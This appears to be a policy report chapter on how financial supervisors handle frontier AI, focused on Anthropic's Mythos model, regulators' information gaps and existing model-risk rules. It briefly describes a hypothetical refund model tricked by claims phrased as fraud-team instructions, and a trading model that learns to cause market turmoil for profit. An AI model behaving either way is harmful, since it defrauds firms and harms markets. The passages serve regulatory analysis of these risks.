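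The committee drew partly on a survey of 612 supervised institutions, of which only about a fifth were using or developing AI. Because so few used AI, the committee worried about missed opportunities as well as harm. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and another combines safety, resilience and sustainability. Its 26 recommendations include shared data and computing facilities, a sandbox, and AI models built in India for its financial sector. Firms would need an AI policy approved by their boards, an inventory of their AI systems, adversarial testing, and procedures for reporting AI incidents. The committee also recommended some leniency towards firms whose AI makes a first mistake despite proper safeguards, so that fear of penalties would not stop them from trying the technology.

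Like the summit agenda, the committee's recommendations include testing and incident reporting, but they would place these duties on banks and other supervised firms. The committee did not propose that the Reserve Bank examine developers' frontier models before release. The recommendations are not binding until the Reserve Bank turns them into directions to firms.

The Indian government then took its AI principles from a committee that its bank supervisor had appointed. In November 2025, three months before the government hosted the New Delhi summit, the technology ministry published national AI governance guidelines that adapted the committee's seven principles for use across all sectors.

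## What regulators can find out about frontier models

A supervisor that wants to act on frontier AI has to know what the models can do and how that could hurt the firms it supervises. It can learn this from safety institutes, developers, the supervised firms, and its own staff and their tools. Financial authorities needed all four sources in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

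### Test results from safety institutes

In May 2026 the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said jointly that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at much higher speed and lower cost. Making that judgement requires testing the models or relying on someone who has tested them, so British regulators depend on the AI Security Institute to pass on what it learns.

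Few links of this kind are public. The clearest is in a letter to ministers dated 1 April 2026, in which the Bank of England promised to continue working with the institute on frontier AI agents. The letter gives no details of joint tests, staff secondments or access to unpublished results. The two bodies may cooperate much more closely than the public record suggests, since neither would want to publish a method for attacking banks.

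Even complete test results would give a bank supervisor only part of the information needed to judge how much damage a model could do to a particular bank. An institute can find out whether a model can break into a test network, but it doesn't know which old programs the bank runs or how long the bank takes to fix them, both of which affect the damage.

Developers can also refuse to take part, because testing in Britain is voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. When a developer refuses, any regulator that relies on the institute's tests has no test results for that model.

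### Briefings from Anthropic and access to Mythos

American officials heard about Mythos early. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the chief executives of five systemically important banks, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Anthropic had worked with the federal government on Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a small group of vetted companies for defensive use.

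The Federal Reserve then went at least three months without access to the model it had warned about, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished in July. The Fed declined to comment, and it was unclear whether it had gained access by then. This is hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report from May, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). It cited unnamed people who said that the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks while regulators and banks tested the new technology. The Fed may have been testing other recent models, or only the Comptroller's office may have had Mythos. The pause gave banks time to repair their systems, but it also deprived supervisors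 of the information about banks' weaknesses that examinations provide.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, said on 1 May that the Fed would keep considering its supervisory approach "as we learn more about this tool", according to GARP, a professional association of risk managers. Officials withheld some of what they did know. When Representative Bill Foster asked four federal regulators which banks had access to the tool, or how many, all four said they could not disclose this, Punchbowl News reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the American banking system had early access.

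Authorities elsewhere had less information. Speaking about the announcement in New York in April, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that "you wake up to find" that Anthropic may have cracked the world of cyber risk open, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. His remark suggests that he heard the news when everybody else did. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from the G20 countries. That month the board was gathering what its members knew about Mythos to share it, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States had little access, according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*.

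Bailey then asked Anthropic to discuss the model's capabilities with the board's members. By 18 May the company had agreed, according to two people familiar with the plan cited in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried as *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). About 40 organisations, most of them American, had access to the model at that time, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic had accepted a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, and had agreed to give high-level briefings to the European Commission and some other foreign bodies.

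Reuters could not immediately verify the plan to brief the board, and these reports describe only an agreement to hold a briefing. At the end of August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned about the risks of frontier AI, but it does not show how much Anthropic had told Bailey.

A developer decides what goes into a briefing. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A supervisor without access to the model cannot check such a claim, and the company has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, as well as good reasons for caution. The FSB's members include China, so an American company would probably have kept its briefing general in any case.

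With access to the model, a supervisor's staff could check the claims themselves, if they had the skill. But they would learn little about a particular bank unless the bank also let them run the model on its private software. A list of flaws is also not much use to a bank that cannot repair them. Mint reported that Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, worried that companies with access might find more vulnerabilities than they could deal with.

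### What supervisors ask firms

Supervisors can usually order the firms they supervise to answer questions. The Bank of England has repeatedly surveyed firms about AI. On 14 May 2026 the FCA reopened its AI Input Zone, where it collects views on good and poor uses of AI, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026).

Most authorities do much less. The broadest evidence is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published on 28 April 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 130 central banks and other authorities, 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) and 146 AI vendors. Up to 120 of the authorities answered its questions about the data they collect from industry.

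| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Fraud and disinformation using AI | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Markets moving together because of AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |
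| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |

The row on cyber risk is the most relevant to Mythos. In the same survey, 57 percent of regulators put cyber threats from hostile uses of AI among the top risks in finance, but only 13 percent collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defences. The regulators answered before Mythos was announced, so some of those without plans may have made them since.

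Data from firms also have limits that better questionnaires would not remove. A bank can report which models it buys, but it knows only what the suppliers disclose about them, and British firms had already complained that this was too little. It also cannot report which model a criminal is using against it.

Data from firms are most useful for showing how many of them depend on the same developer. The Cambridge researchers found that 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, as did 48 percent of regulators and 69 percent of all respondents, including vendors. They called this a notable consideration for critical third-party risk, the danger that one supplier's failure disrupts many firms at once. But the question was about use, and respondents could name several developers, so the figures don't show how many firms would be in trouble without OpenAI's models.

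### Regulators' own staff and tools

Two in ten authorities reported advanced adoption of AI, compared with four in ten firms. The Cambridge researchers counted adoption as advanced if an organisation was scaling AI up or using it to transform itself. Of the other authorities, 33 percent of the total were running pilots and 48 percent were exploring AI or hardly using it. Among all authorities, 24 percent used no foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks), compared with 5 percent of firms. About 12 percent of authorities used any of Anthropic's models, so few supervisors knew even the company's ordinary products when Mythos appeared. Nearly half of authorities said a lack of training held back their use of AI, and nearly half cited a lack of talent.

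Global News (2026) reported the survey under the headline *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* and questioned whether authorities could monitor such models. The survey is only indirect evidence on that question, because it measured how much authorities use AI, and an authority can use AI widely without knowing much about frontier models. Staff who use a language model every day to sort complaints might learn a good deal about how such systems go wrong, but they would not learn whether a new model can break into a payment system. Only 20 of the 106 authorities for which work on cyber risk and operational resilience was relevant were using or piloting AI for it.

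The Cambridge researchers also argue that regulators must adopt AI agents to keep up with the firms they oversee. Some experience with these tools would surely help, but bank supervisors have judged trading desks for decades without trading themselves. An authority that buys the tools in a hurry could also find that it does not know how to use them. In November 2026, supervisors were still warning that such tools must be properly embedded, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026).

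The lack of skilled staff is more worrying than the lack of tools. Writing as Bank of Italy officials, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025) argue in *From principles to practice* that authorities with limited resources put their core tasks before exploratory work on new technology, while private financial institutions have better expertise, more computing power and more data. They warn that, in the worst case, firms see this gap and take more risks because they expect the regulator not to notice.

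### How far to trust the survey

Participation was voluntary, and the centre recruited respondents through partner organisations, professional networks and LinkedIn. Respondents assessed themselves. The researchers checked the answers for consistency but did not verify them independently. They acknowledge that institutions with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make the true adoption rate lower than the reported one.

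The choice of countries may bias the results in the opposite direction. The published list of participating authorities includes the Bank of England, the FCA and the European Central Bank, but no national authority from the United States, Japan, Germany, France or mainland China. The only two North American authorities are Canadian. Emerging and developing economies, defined as all countries below the World Bank's high-income level, supplied 79 of the 130 authorities. The survey is therefore good evidence that many of the world's financial authorities know little about AI in the firms they supervise, but weak evidence about the authorities that supervise the largest American banks.

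### Poorer countries have the least information

In the Cambridge figures, a third of authorities in advanced economies reported advanced adoption of AI, compared with 10 percent in emerging and developing economies, where 63 percent were still exploring AI or hardly using it. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only 3 percent of authorities had reached the scaling stage and none had gone further.

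Shortages of money and staff explain part of the gap. In a contribution to the Cambridge report, World Bank economists describe authorities that have fragmented data and outdated computer systems and struggle to attract and keep specialists, especially in Africa. Many have limited capacity to follow how their financial sectors use AI. Authorities in poorer countries were nonetheless more hopeful about AI. Thirty-six percent expected it to transform their ability to meet their objectives by 2030, compared with 17 percent in advanced economies.

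These authorities are also badly placed to learn from others, because few poorer countries have a safety institute and most of the organisations with access to Mythos were American. Yet they may need the information more urgently than better-informed authorities do. Attackers can operate in any country, and International Monetary Fund officials warned in May that attackers may target regions with weaker defences, as The Irish Times reported.

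### Forums for pooling knowledge

Borgogno and Perrazzelli argue that authorities should share their scarce expertise because none can deal with AI alone. One of their examples is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the FCA works with the regulators for competition, communications and data protection. The forum suits problems that fall under more than one of these regulators, such as a bank's chatbot that mishandles personal data while giving bad advice. It is less suited to the Mythos problem because the Bank of England, which is responsible for financial stability, is not a member.

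The Bank of England has its own forum, the AI Consortium, which it runs with the FCA. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that twenty members attended the June meeting, most of them from banks, insurers and technology firms. One group of members, which had studied how AI might spread trouble between firms, warned that small errors could build up across many firms at once and might become visible only when the firms were compared. A supervisor can make that comparison, which no single bank can do. Another group had surveyed its own professional contacts and found few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power.

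Members also discussed Mythos, which they thought showed the need for cooperation across sectors and borders. Some wanted standard reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures. JPMorgan and Amazon's cloud business each had a member at the meeting, and both companies were among those with access to the model. The minutes do not record who said what, or whether anybody described using Mythos. Observers came from the Treasury, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator. The attendance list includes nobody from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the Bank heard mainly from users of frontier models. The consortium meets quarterly and planned to publish its findings later in the year, so this information was slow to arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* reports that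 the British authorities said they would work with industry on cyber risk through another body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group.

Financial authorities look mostly to the EU and to each other for international guidance on AI. When the Cambridge researchers asked which outside frameworks on AI they consulted, 42 percent named the EU's AI Act and 41 percent named guidance from financial standard-setters such as the FSB. Only 9 percent named multilateral or ethical frameworks such as UNESCO's. None of the nine answers in the published results mentions the AI summits. If the summit agenda reaches these authorities, it probably does so through the bodies they already consult.

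### Whether capacity or a mandate comes first

Borgogno and Perrazzelli's account implies that whether regulators take up a summit's agenda depends on their capacity, since an authority without experts cannot judge a frontier model even if its government tells it to. Regulators seem to agree that they need more capacity. In the Cambridge survey, 79 percent said that investing in supervisory tools, skills and test environments should be a priority.

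Herrera, Chitman and Zárate Moreno of the Inter-American Development Bank, who also contributed to the Cambridge report, put the legal mandate earlier. In their list of what a supervisor needs before AI can help it, a mandate to request data beyond ordinary financial statements comes second, after a sound model of supervision and ahead of data governance and technology. Without that mandate, even excellent analysts have little data to work with. A clear mandate can also increase an authority's capacity by giving it a reason to ask for money and staff.

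The Federal Reserve's experience supports this second view as far as developers are concerned. The Fed is one of the best-staffed financial authorities in the world, yet it went months without access to the model. More engineers would not have helped, because the decision lay with Anthropic, which had agreed with the White House to keep distribution narrow. The Fed was still able to warn banks in April, since naming a risk and summoning chief executives takes authority and good contacts but not much technical skill.

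Inside the regulatory perimeter, capacity matters more than legal powers. Most bank supervisors can already ask banks which models they use, so a missing mandate is unlikely to explain why 43 percent had no plan to collect such data. A lack of staff, or of interest before Mythos, is more plausible, although the published figures don't include reasons. In poorer countries, staff shortages are so severe that new legal powers alone would change little. An authority that had barely begun to use AI could gain the right to see developers' test results and still need help to understand them.

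## How financial authorities fitted AI into existing rules, 2022 to early 2026

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, the UK government and UK financial regulators published separate papers on the risks of AI. The government's was a discussion paper on frontier AI, which *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) presented as the first official British report on the subject. (The paper's web page dates it a day earlier.) The Bank of England and the FCA published FS2/23, a feedback statement summarising what firms and others had told them about AI and machine learning in finance.

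UK government officials wrote *Frontier AI* (2023) to inform the discussions at Bletchley, and outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed it. On the paper's web page, the UK government (2023) named misuse, social harms and loss of control as dangers. The paper mentions finance under loss of control, in a passage that appears in *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the passage, an AI that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe only if it also had power over important systems, such as military or financial ones. The passage calls this risk hypothetical and "hotly disputed".

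FS2/23 originated in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), a discussion paper known as DP5/22 that the Bank issued jointly with the FCA. The two authorities published it on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took responses until the following February. Respondents could comment on ChatGPT, but the questions predated it. The shared publication date is therefore weak evidence that the summit influenced the financial authorities.

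| | The government's frontier AI paper | The financial authorities' FS2/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Misuse, social harms, loss of control | Poor data, models that are hard to explain, unfair treatment of customers, reliance on outside suppliers |
| Who should act | The paper set no duties; the summit looked mainly to developers | Regulated firms and their senior managers, with regulators clarifying the rules |
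| Remedy | A shared understanding of the risks, as a basis for discussion | Existing rules, with guidance that regulators keep up to date |

FS2/23 contained no proposals, and the government's paper explicitly did not represent the government's position. But the financial authorities had already indicated that they leaned towards using existing rules. DP5/22 asked whether clarifying those rules would be enough to manage AI or whether a new approach was needed, and described the authorities' own approach as "largely limited to clarifying" how the rules applied and filling any gaps.

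The authorities traced the risks of AI in finance to three stages: the data, the model and the firm's oversight of it. Bad data can produce a bad model, which does more damage if nobody in the firm is responsible for checking it. They then sorted the possible harms by their own statutory objectives. A model might exploit customers' weaknesses, help firms collude, cause a bank to misjudge its risks, or lead many traders to buy and sell the same things at once. All of these harms start with a financial firm using AI. A supervisor working from this list will look for frontier risk inside the firms it supervises, and will find only a reduced form of it there.

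### One concern under four sets of rules

The signatories at Bletchley worried about models whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully predict. Suppose a bank lets such a model handle disputed card payments. The model reads the customer's messages and account, decides whether a claim looks genuine, and can refund up to £500 without anyone's approval. It does well in tests. A few weeks after launch, some customers discover a flaw that nobody designed and nobody at the bank knew about. The model will pay almost any claim worded as an instruction from the bank's fraud team.

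In Britain, four sets of existing rules and expectations could apply to this bank. All of them are technology-neutral.

Under the PRA's principles for model risk management, the bank has to list the model in an inventory and grade it by how much harm its errors could do. People who did not build or choose the model must test it before use, and the bank must monitor it afterwards. If the testers find the model unreliable, the bank can lower the £500 limit or have an employee approve each refund. The principles date from 2023, and Breeden described them as not specific to any technology but written with AI in mind. In October 2025 the PRA met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how to apply the principles to AI, including how to validate a model independently and how much a bank should be able to explain about the model's results.

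Validation works best where a bank can compare a model's predictions with later outcomes, such as loan defaults. Customers can write almost anything to a model, so good results on ten thousand old disputes are only weak evidence of how it will handle a new attempt to trick it. The developer may also update the model, leaving the bank with test results for a version it no longer uses. The principles cover only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out insurers and many smaller banks.

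The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes it harder for bank executives to blame an AI model when something goes wrong. A bank must tell regulators in writing what each top executive is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can penalise that person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who might have to explain an AI system's mistakes to the FCA therefore has a strong personal reason to ask about testing before launch. The authorities particularly emphasised this regime in DP5/22, and most respondents thought existing governance arrangements of this kind were adequate for AI.

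It is hard to define what counts as reasonable. If the bank tested the model as thoroughly as any competitor would have and the model still did something no one expected, the executive has probably met the standard, even though customers found the trick. A regulator could demand more testing next time, but the regime doesn't set how much is enough for this sort of system. It also doesn't cover managers at the AI developer, who may have known much more about the model's weaknesses.

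Operational resilience rules suit unpredictable models better because they are designed on the assumption that something will fail. Banks identify their important business services, set the longest disruption that customers and markets could tolerate, and test whether they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The cause of the disruption hardly matters. For example, if a bank has to switch off its refund model on a Friday evening, it needs enough trained staff to handle disputes by hand on Monday.

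These rules address interruptions, but the refund model kept running and answered customers promptly while it gave away the bank's money. Scenario testing also depends on what the people writing the scenarios think is plausible. According to Breeden, an AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with industry, has published two severe cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Such scenarios are useful to banks, but they can become too mild when the next model comes out.

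The bank bought its model, so outsourcing rules probably apply as well. For an important contract, the PRA expects a bank to investigate the supplier, notify the PRA, secure rights to information and audit, and have a plan for ending the contract. A well-drafted contract would require the developer to announce updates in advance so that the bank could repeat its tests. The resilience group's taskforce also published a "shared responsibility model", a baseline for how AI suppliers and financial firms divide the management of security risks.

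A right to information helps only if the supplier has the information, and the developer may not have known about the fraud-team trick. A small bank is also unlikely to get special terms from a company with hundreds of millions of users, and it may not deal with the developer at all if it buys the refund tool from a software firm that built it on someone else's model. Exit plans may not help either, because another developer's model may have the same weakness.

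Together, the four regimes would probably limit the damage in this case. The bank would notice the losses, someone would have to answer for them, staff could take over, and the contract might oblige the developer to help. Like the EU's AI Act, the regimes deal much less well with a criminal who uses a model to break into the bank, because the criminal's model would not be in the bank's inventory and the bank would have no contract with its developer. Only the resilience rules, and the executive responsible for meeting them, would then help much.

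### American supervisors leave generative AI out

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance, by contrast, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change.

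The definition of a model may be part of the explanation. The American agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", such as the probability that a borrower will default. A chatbot's answer to a customer is not obviously such an estimate. The PRA's definition also covers models with qualitative output, so a British bank would struggle to argue that its refund model fell outside it. But the American definition cannot be the whole reason, because the agencies would not have needed to exclude language models by name if the definition already kept them out.

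The new guidance is also less strict about the models it does cover. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promised that not following it would not lead to supervisory criticism. The old guidance was not binding either, but examiners could criticize a bank for not following it, so the promise removes much of the pressure to comply.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI themselves. A defender of the agencies could reply that banks still have a general legal duty to operate safely, whatever software they use, and that detailed validation rules written in early 2026 might have been obsolete by year's end. The agencies also planned to publish a request for information soon on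 banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Still, the exclusion counts against the view that neutral rules adapt by themselves. Bank staff had used the regime for fifteen years to question models they did not trust, yet supervisors declared that it did not apply to the models whose behaviour is hardest to predict. They did so ten days after American officials briefed bank chiefs about Mythos, which could reasonably have left banks unsure how worried to be. However, drafting had presumably begun long before the briefing, and the guidance concerns models that banks use, whereas the briefing was about a model that could be used against them.

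### What the international bodies concluded

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looked at AI as early as 2017 and returned to it in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a year after the Bletchley summit. The FSB's announcement of the report (2024) named four weaknesses in the financial system that AI could make worse: dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks and model risk. The FSB concluded that existing frameworks addressed many of these, but that more work might be needed to make sure the frameworks were comprehensive enough.

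Three of the four main weaknesses could have appeared in a report on cloud computing or algorithmic trading. But the FSB also warned of a longer-term risk outside those four, that misaligned AI systems, meaning those not calibrated to stay within legal and ethical limits, could harm financial stability. Misalignment is a central idea in frontier AI research, so some of the summits' vocabulary had reached finance by then.

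The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors with training and research, reviewed AI regulation around the world in December 2024. It similarly judged that existing financial regulation covered most of the risks, so separate AI rules might not be necessary for now, although firms could use clearer guidance on governance, staff expertise, data, model risk and suppliers. The institute later summarised the FSB's report for supervisors in the BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), and attributed the spread of AI in finance partly to advances in large language models and partly to firms' wish to cut costs and stay competitive.

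The FSB's next report, in October 2025, was about how authorities could monitor the adoption of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), the board surveyed its members, interviewed some of them and consulted outsiders. It paid particular attention to financial firms' reliance on a few suppliers. This focus was sensible because few authorities collected such data, but the report did not change firms' duties. In 2026 the FSB began preparing sound practices for firms that use AI.

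The Bank of England went further in a paper of April 2025. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, chose four areas to watch:

1. Banks and insurers might rely more on AI for central decisions such as lending and pricing risk.
2. Traders might use more AI in financial markets.
3. An AI supplier might fail and disrupt the firms that depend on it.
4. Attackers might use AI against financial firms.

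The fourth area is the closest to the Bletchley worry about misuse, because it does not depend on a bank using any AI itself. Under the second area, the committee considered a trading model that learns that market turmoil increases its profits and then acts to cause it. This is a financial version of the fear about loss of control. The model pursues the goal its owner gave it by a method the owner would never have approved, and harms everyone else in the market. Validation within a single bank is unlikely to find this behaviour, because it may appear only when the model interacts with other models.

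The Bank has since worked on the problem with foreign authorities. Breeden described simulations of AI agents trading with each other, intended to show when they might all sell at once and worsen a crisis. The researchers could also explore whether the goals that firms give such agents should take the public interest into account. This work is far from producing a rule, but it analyses what a frontier-type risk means for a financial regulator's own objective, which is the second step of uptake.

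The G7 Cyber Expert Group, a forum for the financial authorities of seven large economies, published a statement on AI and cyber attacks in September 2025. The group rightly identified AI-assisted attacks as a danger seven months before Mythos. It described how AI could help attackers as well as defenders and suggested questions for financial firms to ask themselves, but said it was not setting guidance or regulatory expectations.

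These bodies can't fairly be blamed for not writing rules, because they have no power to bind anyone, but they did narrow the range of acceptable views. Bank supervisors could cite the FSB and the Financial Stability Institute in support of leaving their rules alone, but not in support of special rules for frontier models.

### The case for leaving the rules neutral

Most British firms supported that position. Many respondents to DP5/22 saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, and Woods and Breeden told ministers in 2024 that the feedback confirmed that the Bank's framework was "well equipped" to capture AI. The Treasury Committee heard from the trade bodies for banks, insurers and financial markets on 7 May 2025 (Treasury Committee, *AI in financial services*, 2025). Firms at the Bank's roundtables late that year were still mostly content with the existing rules.

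They argue that AI magnifies familiar risks. A customer wrongly refused a loan is equally badly off whether the mistake came from a crude scorecard, a tired employee or a language model. If extra duties apply only to the language model, lenders have a reason to go back to the scorecard even if it makes more mistakes. A bank that already validates its models, assigns responsibility for them and checks its suppliers would also have to repeat this work in a different format for a second set of officials. Finally, technology-neutral rules need no legal definition of AI.

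The argument that existing rules are enough because AI magnifies familiar risks is mostly convincing for a bank's own use of AI. It is less convincing for risks that a single bank cannot see. Two hundred firms may each validate the same model and satisfy their own supervisors, then all sell the same bonds on the same afternoon. Familiar risks may also need new requirements if AI magnifies them enough. For example, supervisors would want to change their demands if bank runs became a hundred times faster.

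Firms were also less attached to technology-neutral rules than their general statements suggest. In their responses to DP5/22, they asked for AI guidance that regulators would keep up to date, with examples of good practice, and they raised concerns about models and data from outside suppliers. Guidance on how a neutral rule applies to AI is in practice specific to AI, so the disagreement was mainly about who would write it, how detailed it would be, and whether a firm could get into trouble for ignoring it.

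### The Treasury Committee objects to "wait and see"

On 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, in which MPs accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of taking a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer rules and the senior managers regime apply to AI. They also urged the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under direct financial oversight as critical third parties.

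None of this required new powers. The committee stayed close to the approach it was criticising, since it proposed neither a new AI law for finance nor duties to test frontier models before release. It complained that the authorities kept saying their rules applied without showing firms how, and that they were not using powers they already had.

In its first response, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*, the government repeated to MPs that it and the regulators judged that the existing framework could regulate AI effectively. The full replies appeared on 16 April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), and the Treasury insisted that it supported safe adoption of AI, not adoption at any cost.

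On consumer rules and accountability, the FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It added that it already ran a sandbox for AI and that its Mills Review was examining how AI might affect retail finance into the 2030s. It also described AI's implications for cyber resilience as a system-wide problem and said it was exploring new ways to help. The review offered little guidance to firms that wanted to know how much testing a senior manager should insist on.

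The Bank engaged more closely with the committee's request for stress tests of market shocks driven by AI. In an ordinary stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession, banks calculate their losses, and the supervisors check whether each bank would still have enough capital. Breeden agreed that AI stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one. Instead, the Bank was running scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, which would feed into its wider stress testing, and was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.

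This caution is reasonable because supervisors have no record of a crash caused by AI agents. They can base a hypothetical recession on past ones, but the numbers in a dedicated AI test would be largely invented, and a bank that had to raise capital because of them would have grounds for complaint. However, the Bank's own scenario analysis mainly informs the Bank, while the committee's stated purpose was to build firms' readiness. Firms learn most from a test when they have to take part and explain their results, and the cyber tests come closer to this than the economic scenarios do.

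Much of the Bank's reply dealt with the financial risk from investment in AI, which the summits had barely discussed. Since October 2025 the Financial Policy Committee had warned that the prices of AI-related shares might fall sharply, and that developers were increasingly borrowing to pay for data centres. Shares in software companies had already fallen in early 2026, partly because investors feared that AI would take away their business. To a central bank, an AI developer is also a borrower whose failure could hurt lenders, even if its models are perfectly safe.

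The committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" seems fair. The Bank had surveyed firms, met their risk officers, set up a consortium, run simulations and written a serious paper on financial stability, but nearly all of this work was gathering information. The only expectations for banks' use of models that Breeden listed were the model risk principles of 2023, which were technology-neutral and which the Bank intended to build on during 2026. Firms had more meetings to attend and more surveys to fill in, but what they had to do about AI had changed very little. The Bank defended this as a deliberate choice.

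The Bank justified waiting with an assessment that its Financial Policy Committee published on 1 April. The committee said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would threaten the system, although the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The committee may well have been right about how banks were using AI. Its assessment was much less reassuring about attackers, who could use AI whether or not banks had adopted it. Within a week, American officials were warning bank chiefs about Mythos.

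## Risk judged by a model's capability and risk judged by its use

The Bletchley signatories promised "risk-based policies", and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also calls its approach to AI risk-based, but summits and financial regulators mean different things by the term. It could describe both the approach of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which had looked at how banks were using AI, and that of the American officials who warned about Mythos, who were worried about what the model could do whether or not any bank used it.

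Capability-based assessment means judging risk by what a model can do, regardless of where people use it. Assessors choose a severe harm, set a threshold of ability at which a model could cause it, and test the model against that threshold. Ministers discussed thresholds of this kind in Seoul. A threshold for cyber attacks might be the ability to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and exploit it without human help. Once a model can do this, one hostile user can cause serious damage, even if a million others use the model for routine office work. The developer is best placed to respond, by holding the model back, restricting access or adding safeguards.

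Use-based assessment means judging risk by the task a firm gives a system and the consequences if it fails. Assessors ask how much the firm and its customers depend on the task (its materiality), how much the system does before a person checks it (its autonomy), how bad an error would be, and whether anyone could undo it. A crude program that can close customers' accounts therefore poses far more risk than a highly capable model that suggests titles for internal presentations. The firm can reduce the risk by adding a reviewer, lowering a limit or cutting off the system's access to data.

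A capability test produces one rating for a model, and that rating applies to every customer. A bank that judges risk by use could rate the same model differently for each task.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is the most widely agreed statement of the use-based method in finance. The FSB put it out for consultation on 10 June and published the final version on 15 October. Officials planned it as "a US G20 deliverable", according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The document sets out 12 practices for financial firms of all types. In June the FSB offered them as a menu, not an international standard, though it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to consult them.

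Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole firm. The board decides how much AI risk the firm will accept and may ban some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Managers make particular people responsible for AI, include it in ordinary risk management, record where the firm uses it, and keep staff skills and controls up to date.

Practices 5 to 10 concern individual uses. A bank rates the materiality and risk of each use at the start and again later, and this rating influences most of the other decisions, including which model to choose, how much to test it, and how closely people should supervise it. The bank also has to check that its data are accurate and secure. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its results, the bank can choose a more explainable one or add other controls to compensate, such as having an employee review every loan application the model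 refuses.

Practices 11 and 12 deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers. Banks include AI-related attacks in their security exercises, share information about them, and examine how much they depend on a few AI companies.

A small firm, or one with only low-risk uses, can apply fewer of the practices or simplify them. A credit union whose staff use a chatbot to draft newsletters would not need a global bank's testing programme.

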